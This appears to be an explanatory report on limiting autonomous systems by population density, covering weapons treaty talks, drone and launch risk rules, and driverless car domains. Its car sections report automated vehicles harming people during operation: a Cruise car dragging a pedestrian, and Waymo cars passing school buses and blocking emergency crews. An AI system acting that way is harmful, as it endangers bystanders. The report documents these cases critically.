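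The directive and the ICRC's proposal both limit how long and where a weapon can operate, but the directive lets the commander set those limits. A commander who intended a munition to circle over a city for nine hours would satisfy this requirement, though the law of war might still forbid the attack. The directive also doesn't require civilians to be absent or ban weapons that target people.

US Defense Department policy requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases by intercepting incoming missiles. This is a kind of graded limit, but it depends on what the weapon defends and what it may shoot at, rather than on how many civilians are nearby.

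### The case against new limits

Russia argues that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. He accepted that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. He also thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, an argument that does not depend on where they are used.

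The ICRC's analysis gives this position some support. The ICRC believes that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead a state to impose many of the proposed limits. If so, a treaty would add less than its supporters hope. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires, so a treaty would set a common standard. It also concedes that some of its concerns go beyond what the law now covers. Russia's reviewers seem unlikely to find a duty to avoid populated areas when its diplomats deny that any new restriction is necessary.

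Turkey's objection is narrower. Its delegate told the expert group that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This is a reasonable point but a weak argument against the ICRC's limits, because the ICRC doesn't expect anyone to approve each strike either. Limits on time and area are most useful when nobody is in constant control, because they restrict how much can go wrong.

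The Turkish delegate also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey reads "must" in the text as meaning only that each state must meet its existing obligations. Austria
 joined Additional Protocol I and Turkey never did, so on this reading the same sentence could require more of Austria than of Turkey.

JURIST, a legal news service, reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty bans at the conference in November 2026. Voluntary norms could contain the same limits on time and area, and governments can agree on them faster. But a commander under pressure, or a new government, can drop them more easily. The Pentagon, for example, can rewrite its own directive without asking anyone else.

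A more practical objection is that a strict rule about civilians could lead to civilian deaths. American forces in Baghdad used a land version of the ship's gun to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, with rounds that exploded in the air so that they wouldn't fall on the city intact. Taken literally, the ICRC's proposal would have barred the crew from letting that gun fire automatically, because civilians lived all around it. Negotiators could make an exception for supervised weapons that only intercept projectiles, much as the Pentagon exempts them from senior review. An exception for weapons that attack targets on the ground would be harder to justify.

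### What happened to the limits in the negotiations

The main negotiations take place under the CCW, the 1980 convention that also covers incendiary weapons and mines. Its members discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. From 2024, In den Bosch turned such points into a draft that he revised as the talks went on.

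The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) lists limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously, so that the people responsible for it can anticipate and control its effects. The draft separately calls for a defined perimeter and for using the weapons only against military objects, to make harm to civilians less likely. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon or have it destroy or disable itself, and for preventing the software from significantly changing the mission without human intervention.

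These provisions were weaker than the ICRC's proposal. They used the word "should" for what states were to do and set no maximum time, area or number. A perimeter around a city would have satisfied the wording, since the draft did not require the area inside to be free of civilians. The draft also did not ban weapons that target people. The experts had agreed to the text only provisionally, and no part of it was final until they agreed on the whole.

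The restriction to military objects was the first major limit to disappear. The ICRC, which took it to mean objects that are military by nature, noted that it was missing from the July 2026 draft. The ICRC asked governments to restore the restriction and add a ban on anti-personnel weapons. It still wanted further limits in any eventual treaty, but it did not propose wording for a rule that civilians must be absent. Perhaps it thought that governments unwilling to limit the targets would never accept such a strict limit on where the weapons could be used.

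In March, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, warned governments against deleting paragraphs for the sake of consensus. The last week of negotiations was difficult. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the deadline. Delegations were also rewriting paragraph 36, which contained the practical measures for human control. One delegate said their country preferred the original version but would accept a new one for the sake of consensus, according to a United Nations transcript.

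The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Removing the reference to predictability also matters for limits on where the weapons are used, because a commander needs a predictable weapon to keep it inside a perimeter.

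It is less clear whether the other limits survived. Human Rights Watch doesn't list duration, geographical scope or the number of engagements among the cuts, and In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still specifies how people should exercise control and judgement. This suggests that these limits survived in some form, though not necessarily in the December wording. A restriction on changes to the mission also seems to have survived, since Turkey explained on the final day how it interpreted one. The Austrian delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but did not say which paragraphs.

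The report defines an autonomous weapon more clearly, as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, resulting in loss of life. In den Bosch stressed that a system's capability counts, not its purpose. A ship's gun designed to destroy missiles would therefore probably qualify, because it could also shoot down an aircraft with people on board.

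This definition could complicate a limit on area. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition may cover loose networks in which one machine spots a target, another checks it and a third attacks, with roles changing between strikes. The parts could be hundreds of kilometres apart. To protect civilians, a perimeter should apply to the place where the strike lands. A future treaty would have to make that explicit, and it might need further rules for where the sensors may search.

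### Two more years

Support for a treaty had grown by then. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the convention. Those 70 are a majority of its 128 members, but under the consensus rule a few states can still block negotiations. By the review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST.

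The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Members will decide after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. The experts can now return to the limits on targets, time and area, but a binding version will still need the consent of the governments that blocked the treaty mandate.

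## How do aviation rules turn population density into limits?

Civil aviation regulators have attached requirements to specific population densities, which arms negotiators have not done. The European method for drones requires more proof of safety as the population density below the flight rises. A proposed American rule would use density to decide which drone companies need closer oversight, while the rules for rocket launches cap the expected harm directly. In crowded places, these rules mostly require better evidence and equipment rather than more human approval.

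The numbers are less exact than they look, because population maps can be badly wrong for a given hour and the safety targets are hardest to check over cities, where they matter most.

### The European score

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need airliner-style certification. JARUS (2024), an international group that drafts drone rules for aviation authorities to adopt, published SORA version 2.5. SORA's target is less than one death on the ground per million flight hours, counting only people not involved in the flight.

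The operator starts with the drone's largest dimension, such as its wingspan, and its top speed. The operator then finds the highest population density anywhere in the flight area or in a buffer around it. A table converts these into a ground risk class, a score for the danger to people below. These are the values for the two smallest sizes of drone:

| People per square kilometre | Typical place | Class, 1 m drone (up to 25 m/s) | Class, 3 m drone (up to 35 m/s) |
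|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | Closed site with no outsiders | 1 | 1 |
| Under 5 | Forest, desert | 2 | 3 |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 | Homes on large plots | 4 | 5 |
| Under 5,000 | Suburbs | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50,000 | Most city centres | 6 | 7 |
| Over 50,000 | Stadium crowds, the densest city districts | 7 | 8 |

Above the lowest bands, each band is ten times as dense as the one before and adds one point. This follows from the multiplication in the earlier formula for expected harm. Suppose a crash would kill everyone in an area of 100 square metres. At 50 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.005 people on average, so the drone could crash about once in 5,000 hours and still meet the target. At 50,000 people per square kilometre, it contains five people, so the drone could crash only about once in 5 million hours.

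The score is crude because the density bands are wide. Going from 49 to 51 people per square kilometre adds a point, but going from 6,000 to 49,000 adds nothing. The score is also cautious because it uses the highest density along the route, so a 25-kilometre route over fields gets a city's score if the last 200 metres cross a city centre. Operators can partly avoid this by assessing parts of the route separately.

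Next, the operator subtracts points for measures that reduce the danger. One point generally requires a reduction of about 90%. Roofs that shelter people, restrictions on when and where the drone flies, and parachutes or other ways of softening the impact can each take off one or two points. Having someone watch the ground during the flight takes off one. If the final class is still above 7, the flight is too risky for this method.

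The danger of hitting a crewed aircraft gets a separate rating, from a (almost no traffic) to d. Another table combines the two ratings into an assurance level from I to VI. The level determines how rigorously the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as design, maintenance, training and human error.

### One drone over farmland and a city

The example below uses a drone with a 3-metre wingspan that is too light to break through the roof of a house. The air risk classes are assumptions, and the other values come from the official tables.

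| Step | Small farms | Dense city |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class from the table | 4 | 7 |
| Credit for sheltering | −1 | −1 |
| Final ground risk class | 3 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Assurance level | II | V |

The operator needs much stronger evidence to fly the same drone over the city. Adding a parachute system that earned a two-point reduction would lower the city's ground risk class to 4 and the assurance level to IV. A better parachute wouldn't lower the assurance level further, because air risk class c requires at least level IV regardless of ground risk.

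The operator of the farmland flight must also account for any nearby town. At 35 metres a second, the drone could fly 6.3 kilometres in three minutes, so the operator must check the average population density out to that distance beyond the flight area. The operator must also look for outdoor crowds within one kilometre. If the surroundings are densely populated, a drone at level II needs stronger safeguards against straying. At levels V and VI, basic safeguards are enough, because the operator has already shown that the drone is unlikely to go out of control.

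JARUS designed the method for all levels of automation, so a drone that flies itself gets the same initial ground risk class as one with a pilot at the controls. Human supervision can then lower the assessed risk. An observer on the ground lowers the ground risk class by one point, and a pilot who keeps the drone in sight can usually lower the air risk by one class. But nobody has to approve each manoeuvre over a city, so the method sets a graded minimum for what an operator must prove and limits autonomy only indirectly.

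### American rules for flying over people

Part 107 of the American aviation regulations covers small drones that stay within the pilot's sight. It has four categories for flight over people who are not involved in the operation. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's final rule, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), the first three depend on the risk of injury and the fourth on an airworthiness certificate.

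Open Exam Prep's *1.6 Operations Over People (Subpart D)*, a study guide for drone pilots, lists the limits for drones flown over people. Category 1 drones weigh at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and have no exposed parts that could cut skin. Category 2 drones have an impact limit of 11 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-kilogram weight dropped 1.5 metres. Category 3 drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds, but they may not make sustained flights over open-air assemblies and may fly only at certain sites.

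The injury limits therefore restrict how badly a collision could hurt one person, regardless of how many people are below. A Category 2 drone has the same impact limit over a lone hiker as over a busy street. This makes sense if the worst likely injury is a bruise, but it would be a poor rule for a heavy drone.

Density matters much more in Part 108, the rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 for drones flying beyond the pilot's sight. It has five categories, from remote land to major city centres. Companies could fly in the less dense ones with a simple permit, subject to limits that depend on the work. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists these among others:

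| Work | Maximum weight | Maximum active drones | Highest density category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 lb (50 kg) | 50 | 2 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 10 | 1 |

A company delivering parcels in Category 4 or 5 would need an operating certificate instead. To get one, it would have to set up a safety management system and a training programme, and the FAA would supervise it more closely. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts, sporting events or crowded parks.

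As in Europe, companies operating over denser areas would face more scrutiny, but a person would not have to approve each action. A certified company would need a flight coordinator who could intervene if necessary, but the coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate. Drone U, a company that trains drone pilots, objects in *Part 108* (2025) that the proposal would remove or greatly restrict manual control. It wants a person to be able to take manual control as a fallback.

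The proposal was still not final at the start of December 2026, so its density categories could still change. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that White House officials had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

### Caps on total and individual risk

For rocket launches, the FAA limits the calculated risk itself. The rule in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, has two main caps for members of the public:

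- The expected number of casualties among all of them must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches.
- The chance that any particular person becomes a casualty must not exceed one in a million per launch.

The cap on individual risk protects people who live in nearly empty places. Suppose a rocket's path crosses a lone farmhouse whose only resident has a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a casualty. The expected number of casualties is 0.00005, half the collective cap. But the resident's risk is 50 times the individual cap, so the launch can't go ahead. With only a collective cap, the company could expose a few people to high risk because they had few neighbours.

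The collective cap protects large populations. Suppose the path crosses a city of a million people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a casualty. That chance is a thousandth of the individual cap, but the expected number of casualties is 0.001, ten times the collective cap. With only an individual cap, the company could expose any number of people as long as each person's risk was small.

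If everyone exposed faces the same risk, the individual cap is stricter for up to 100 people, and the collective cap is stricter above that.

Neither cap rules out a rare disaster. A launch with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would hurt the same 100 people just meets both. The regulations therefore add a test for accidents with severe consequences. The company can meet it by using a system that aborts the flight, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Otherwise, the company must establish the rocket's reliability to the FAA's satisfaction.

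Both caps apply to each launch separately. If a site launched 100 rockets a year, each posing the maximum allowed individual risk to the same farmhouse resident, that person's risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. SORA's target has a similar weakness because it is a rate per flight hour. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying ten hours a day, would fly 365,000 hours a year. At the limit of the target, it would kill someone about every three years, and ten such fleets would kill three or four people a year. Part 108 partly addresses this by limiting fleet size under its permits, but several companies could still fly over the same town.

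A mission director has to give final approval to every launch, whether the rocket will pass over ocean or near a city. After lift-off, the company must follow abort rules it set beforehand.

### Counting the people below

All these calculations need a figure for the number of people on the ground. Authorities usually take it from a grid that divides a country into cells, with a population estimate for each.

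The size of the grid cells can change the ground risk class. Suppose 1,000 people live in one block 200 metres across, with nobody around it. A 200-metre grid shows a density of 25,000 people per square kilometre, which puts the 3-metre drone in class 7. A one-kilometre grid shows 1,000 per square kilometre, which puts it in class 6. For flights up to 152 metres high, JARUS suggests cells a little over 200 metres across. It suggests larger cells for higher flights, presumably because a drone falling from higher up could land in a wider area.

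*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) reports that Part 108 would use LandScan USA, a population model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The model's cells are about 90 metres across. The proposal's highest density category, Category 5, includes everywhere within half a mile of a cell with at least 2,500 people. One very large office tower could therefore put about two square kilometres in Category 5, including any park or river nearby.

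Time of day matters as much as location when assessing population density. EU Drone Port's *SORA 2.5* points out that business districts are denser by day and residential areas by night. Population models handle this differently. Population Explorer's *Why Population Density Matters for UAV Safety*, from a company that sells population data, says WorldPop models where people live, while LandScan models the average population over 24 hours.

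Consider a square kilometre of offices with 300 residents, where 60,000 people are present for eight hours a day. The 3-metre drone gets a different class depending on the figure:

| Population figure | People per square kilometre | Ground risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 300 | 5 |
| 24-hour average | 20,200 | 7 |
| People present at noon | 60,000 | 8 |

A map of residents would understate the noon density by a factor of 200. The 24-hour average is much closer, but it is wrong at noon and at midnight. LandScan USA's separate day and night versions help, although a typical daytime figure still wouldn't show a street festival.

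Operators can ask for credit if they fly only at quiet times. But the standard adjustments only subtract points, so operators have little reason to document busy times. Very large gatherings are an exception, because they put the flight in the highest density band.

Hanberry (2022) found that LandScan, WorldPop and another global model, Gridded Population of the World, distributed people differently. She had to adjust the density thresholds for each model to get roughly the same share of people in urban, suburban and rural areas. A regulator that switched models without changing its thresholds could therefore tighten or loosen the rules by accident.

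Some earlier problems came from the population bands rather than the maps. CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, complained that the lowest band in SORA 2.0 was "sparsely populated", which people commonly took to mean about 250 to 300 people. An area with ten people got the same score despite a much lower risk. The new bands for densities under 5 and under 50 should largely fix this.

### Are the risk models calibrated?

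The evidence behind these rules is thin. JARUS expects its assumptions to be "both credible and conservative", but that is a judgement and isn't based on comparing predicted deaths with actual ones. The assurance levels aren't quantitative either. An operator at level V has shown that it follows stricter practices, which should make crashes rarer, but it hasn't necessarily measured how often they happen.

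EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said the main change to ground risk in version 2.5 of SORA was replacing verbal descriptions of density with numbers. The mathematical model behind the classes stayed the same, and changing the density bands did not test it. *Ground Risk Model for UAVs* (2023) had already criticised SORA because the ground risk score could keep rising when the probability of a death did not. The paper came out before the final text of version 2.5, so its criticism may not apply to every value in the new table.

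To check the target directly, an analyst would need around 3 million flight hours without a death to be about 95% confident that a fleet kills fewer than one person per million hours. The fleet of 100 drones would take about eight years to fly that many.

The crash rate is easier to check, but only over empty land. In the earlier example, the farmland drone was allowed one crash in 5,000 hours. The fleet could support that figure by flying 15,000 hours without a crash, which would take 15 days. Over the city, where the limit was one crash in 5 million hours, the fleet would need 15 million crash-free hours, which would take about 41 years. Regulators therefore have to rely on component tests and flights elsewhere, even though radio interference or wind between tall buildings might make crashes more likely in a city.

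The launch rules are stricter about evidence. The company's method must give results at least as cautious as those from past mishaps, tests or other valid benchmarks. After each flight, the company must compare the data with its assumptions and resolve any inconsistencies before the vehicle flies again. The American method for estimating civilian harm from air strikes had no comparable check when researchers examined it in 2018.

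Part 108 would at least produce some of the missing data on drones. Operators would have to report their flight hours, unplanned landings, losses of control and malfunctions that led to flights into unauthorised areas. Analysts could then estimate crash rates without waiting for fatal accidents.

### Objections to density limits

Drone companies object mainly to fixed cutoffs. Drone U argues that the FAA should give credit for measures such as controlling access to a site or using software that keeps the drone inside a boundary. Otherwise, a small company could need an expensive certificate for a low-risk flight. The complaint is reasonable, since regulators can combine density bands with credit for safety measures, as SORA does. But someone has to verify each claim, which is harder than looking up a cutoff on a map.

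Drone U's criticism of the data is weaker. Drone U objects to LandScan Global's resolution of about one kilometre, but the FAA proposed using LandScan USA, which is much finer.

Pilots of crewed aircraft may find rules based on density hard to follow. Under the proposal, drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, with exceptions that include Category 5 areas. The pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter might therefore need to know the population category of the ground below to know who must give way. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the debate, says that more than half of about 3,100 comments discussed the right-of-way plan. Some commenters warned that rules that vary by area would cause confusion. Others thought it would be too expensive to require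 drones to detect aircraft without transmitters, as the proposal would over Category 5 areas.

There are safety objections too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft, according to Ryan.

A density score also leaves out indirect harm, such as a power cut after a drone hits an electricity substation in open country. JARUS leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, so a flight over the substation would get the same low ground risk class as a flight over an empty field.

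## How are driverless vehicles confined to approved places and conditions?

Each driverless car has an operational design domain, the places and conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself. The maker proposes the domain, and in California and Britain the government has to approve it. European drone rules score flight areas by how many people are in them, but regulators do not score streets this way for driverless cars. Neither California nor Britain limits how many people may be nearby.

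Driverless taxis operated in central San Francisco years before they carried the public on freeways, where there are almost no pedestrians. Published figures suggest that they injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Their most persistent problems have involved school buses and emergency scenes, which can appear on any approved street.

### What the domain includes

The term "operational design domain" means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. It comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering society SAE defines levels of driving automation. ISO/SAE (2021) is a technically equivalent version. A Level 3 car drives itself within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its domain, and a Level 5 car has no limits on its domain. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4.

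ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the standard for describing these domains, sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as road types, lanes and junctions. Environmental conditions include rain, snow, light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. A company might specify streets inside a boundary with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, at any hour, but not in snow.

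The conditions can include crowding. *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) lists traffic density and flow among the dynamic elements, and *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the presence of pedestrians as a yes-or-no condition. This second approach is crude, since one person at a bus stop would count the same as a crowd leaving a stadium.

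More traffic can be a reason to allow more autonomy. ISO/SAE give the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in dense freeway traffic and requires the driver to take over when the traffic clears. A jam is slow and fairly predictable, so it may be easier for the car than an open road.

### At the edge of the domain

A driverless car can stay inside its mapped area by planning its route there. Weather and roadworks are harder to plan for, because they can put a car outside its domain without warning. ISO accepts that no definition will cover everything a car may meet on real roads, so developers have to build in a fallback. In California, a company must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the domain and describe what the cars will do if conditions change. A car might hand over to a driver, ask a remote worker for help, or pull out of traffic and stop.

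Engineers call the final stop a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) says the term can mean either the safest stop the software can manage or the safest stop anyone could expect of a working car on that road. If a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in its lane may be the best it can do, but a car with working sensors would have reached the shoulder. The Stanford Center wants the second meaning to define Level 4, because under the first a company could build a car that only ever stops in its lane and claim that it always reaches a minimal risk condition.

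A stopped car can block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle. The problem grows when many cars stop for the same reason, because dozens of them can jam a district just when emergency crews need the roads. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark, and cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stalled at junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go.

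Leaving the lane is normally a better fallback than stopping in it, but sometimes the car needs to stay where it is. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

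California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The car had been inside its approved domain throughout, so restricting it to that domain did not protect the woman.

### Permission in stages

California requires companies to test with a driver in the car, then without one, before they can deploy driverless cars commercially. Under the current rules, an ordinary driverless car needs at least 100,000 test miles in total, according to the law firm Covington (2026). California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to spread those miles throughout the places and conditions where the car is intended to drive, and to submit a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe.

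The mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where it operates. That is 0.38 per 100,000 miles, so most human drivers would also complete the test without an injury crash. The mileage is more useful for finding obvious faults, and most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

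A company must apply again before it expands the domain to new areas, road types or hours, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. For each new application, it generally needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. If problems appear, the DMV can shrink the area, cut the fleet or the hours, or require a person in the car.

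Emergency officials can also shrink the domain within minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that they will direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's request. The restricted area resembles a commander's no-fire area, except that it can cover any street and lasts only as long as the emergency.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also lets the government authorise a vehicle only for places and circumstances in which it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If someone on board doesn't respond to a prompt to take over, the vehicle must deal with that safely. In 2025, the government planned to pilot self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 and start the full system in the second half of 2027.

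### Who chooses the domain?

Companies first choose where and under what conditions their vehicles will drive. California's DMV can refuse or narrow that domain but doesn't set it. ISO notes that a city council buying a driverless service could define the domain itself, which would give it more influence, but a council that isn't a customer may have little say. In California, a company only has to notify local authorities. The British Act gives local authorities more power, because a taxi-like pilot needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

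In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services separately from the DMV, let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from the city's transport agencies and fire department. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

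The lower daytime cap may reflect busier streets, but California's deployment rules set no threshold for pedestrians or population density. The closest rule bars heavy driverless trucks from most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. The California DMV says this keeps them from making unnecessary detours through residential areas, so the speed limit serves as a rough proxy for where people live.

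### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those human drivers would have over the same distance, whoever was at fault:

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
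| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers combined police crash reports with estimates of the miles people drove. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because comparing Waymo's driving in a busy centre with human driving across the whole city would make Waymo look worse than it is.

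The researchers then raised the human figure because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. This correction is uncertain and may differ between cities, but without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

An earlier peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles, which Waymo summarises, found similar reductions, with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers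 all American driverless operators and finds a mix of crash types consistent with Waymo's results, but it can't be used to estimate how often crashes happen.

The evidence about deaths is much thinner, because at the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have led to only about three deaths over Waymo's distance. The figures also apply only to the domain in which Waymo collected them, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit of the data. The figures would also have been a poor reason to trust Cruise, because they cover only Waymo's vehicles.

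### School buses and emergency scenes

These crash figures don't include cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone. In 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus in Georgia and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off, according to *PE25013 Open Resume*, a file from NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. In Austin, Texas, the school district recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

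Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service and said its software fixes were enough. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars had stopped for a school bus and then moved off before its lights had stopped flashing and its stop arm had retracted, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

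More violations followed. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of the period.

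The district's request for a pause during school hours was a sensible graded limit. Those hours are predictable, and a pause would have removed the danger while engineers worked on the fault. The argument against it is that human drivers would have taken over many of the trips, and on average they hit more pedestrians. Waymo's published comparison groups crashes by city and type, not time of day, so it doesn't show which effect is larger. Driving during school hours is difficult even when no bus is nearby. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. Waymo reported minor injuries.

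Emergency scenes are harder to exclude in advance, because a fire can close any street at any hour. Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes how Texas now requires companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that California will fine companies whose cars block crews for more than 30 minutes. The two-minute rule for clearing an area probably matters more, because 30 minutes is a long delay during a fire.

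### Why crowded streets came early

Companies started driverless service away from the most crowded places. Waymo first opened its service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. When Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, its permit allowed them only on some streets, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. By early 2023, Waymo had driven its first million miles without a human driver, including in the densest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix (Waymo, 2023). It didn't open freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

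Speed is a large part of the explanation. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 60 metres from 65. Stopping in the lane is also far more dangerous on a freeway, where the next driver may arrive at full speed. A city street has many more people on it, but the car has more time to avoid them and can stop more safely if it cannot interpret a situation.

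Mapping and demand also give companies reason to operate in cities. A company has to map every street it uses and keep the data up to date, and each street brings in far more fares in a city. San Francisco has roughly 800,000 residents in about 120 square kilometres. The same area of farmland, at 10 people per square kilometre, would have 1,200.

The safety benefit may also be greatest in dense cities. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, by Waymo's estimate, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Replacing a million miles of human driving would avoid about six injury crashes in San Francisco and about 1.4 in Phoenix. A rule that allowed all driverless cars into dense cities last would have kept Waymo's cars off the streets where they seem to prevent the most injuries, but it would also have kept Cruise's car off the street where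 it dragged the pedestrian.

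## Does human supervision protect people in crowded places?

Many of the limits described so far add human supervision when the risk to people rises. A local commander refers a high casualty estimate to someone more senior, a regulator puts a driver back in a driverless car, and a software agent asks its user before deleting a file. This helps only if the person catches mistakes the machine would otherwise make.

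Human supervision has a poor record when people have to decide quickly or very often. Supervisors do better when they get an early warning, have information that doesn't come from the machine, and face few requests. These conditions are harder to provide in crowded places, although one of the best-documented failures happened on a road with hardly any pedestrians.

### Three ways to supervise

A person can approve each action beforehand, watch the machine and stop it if something goes wrong, or set bounds in advance and let it act within them. Each way makes different demands:

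| Supervision | Time | Information | Attention | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough before every action | What the action will do and why the machine proposes it | Fresh for every request | To refuse, even when others are in a hurry |
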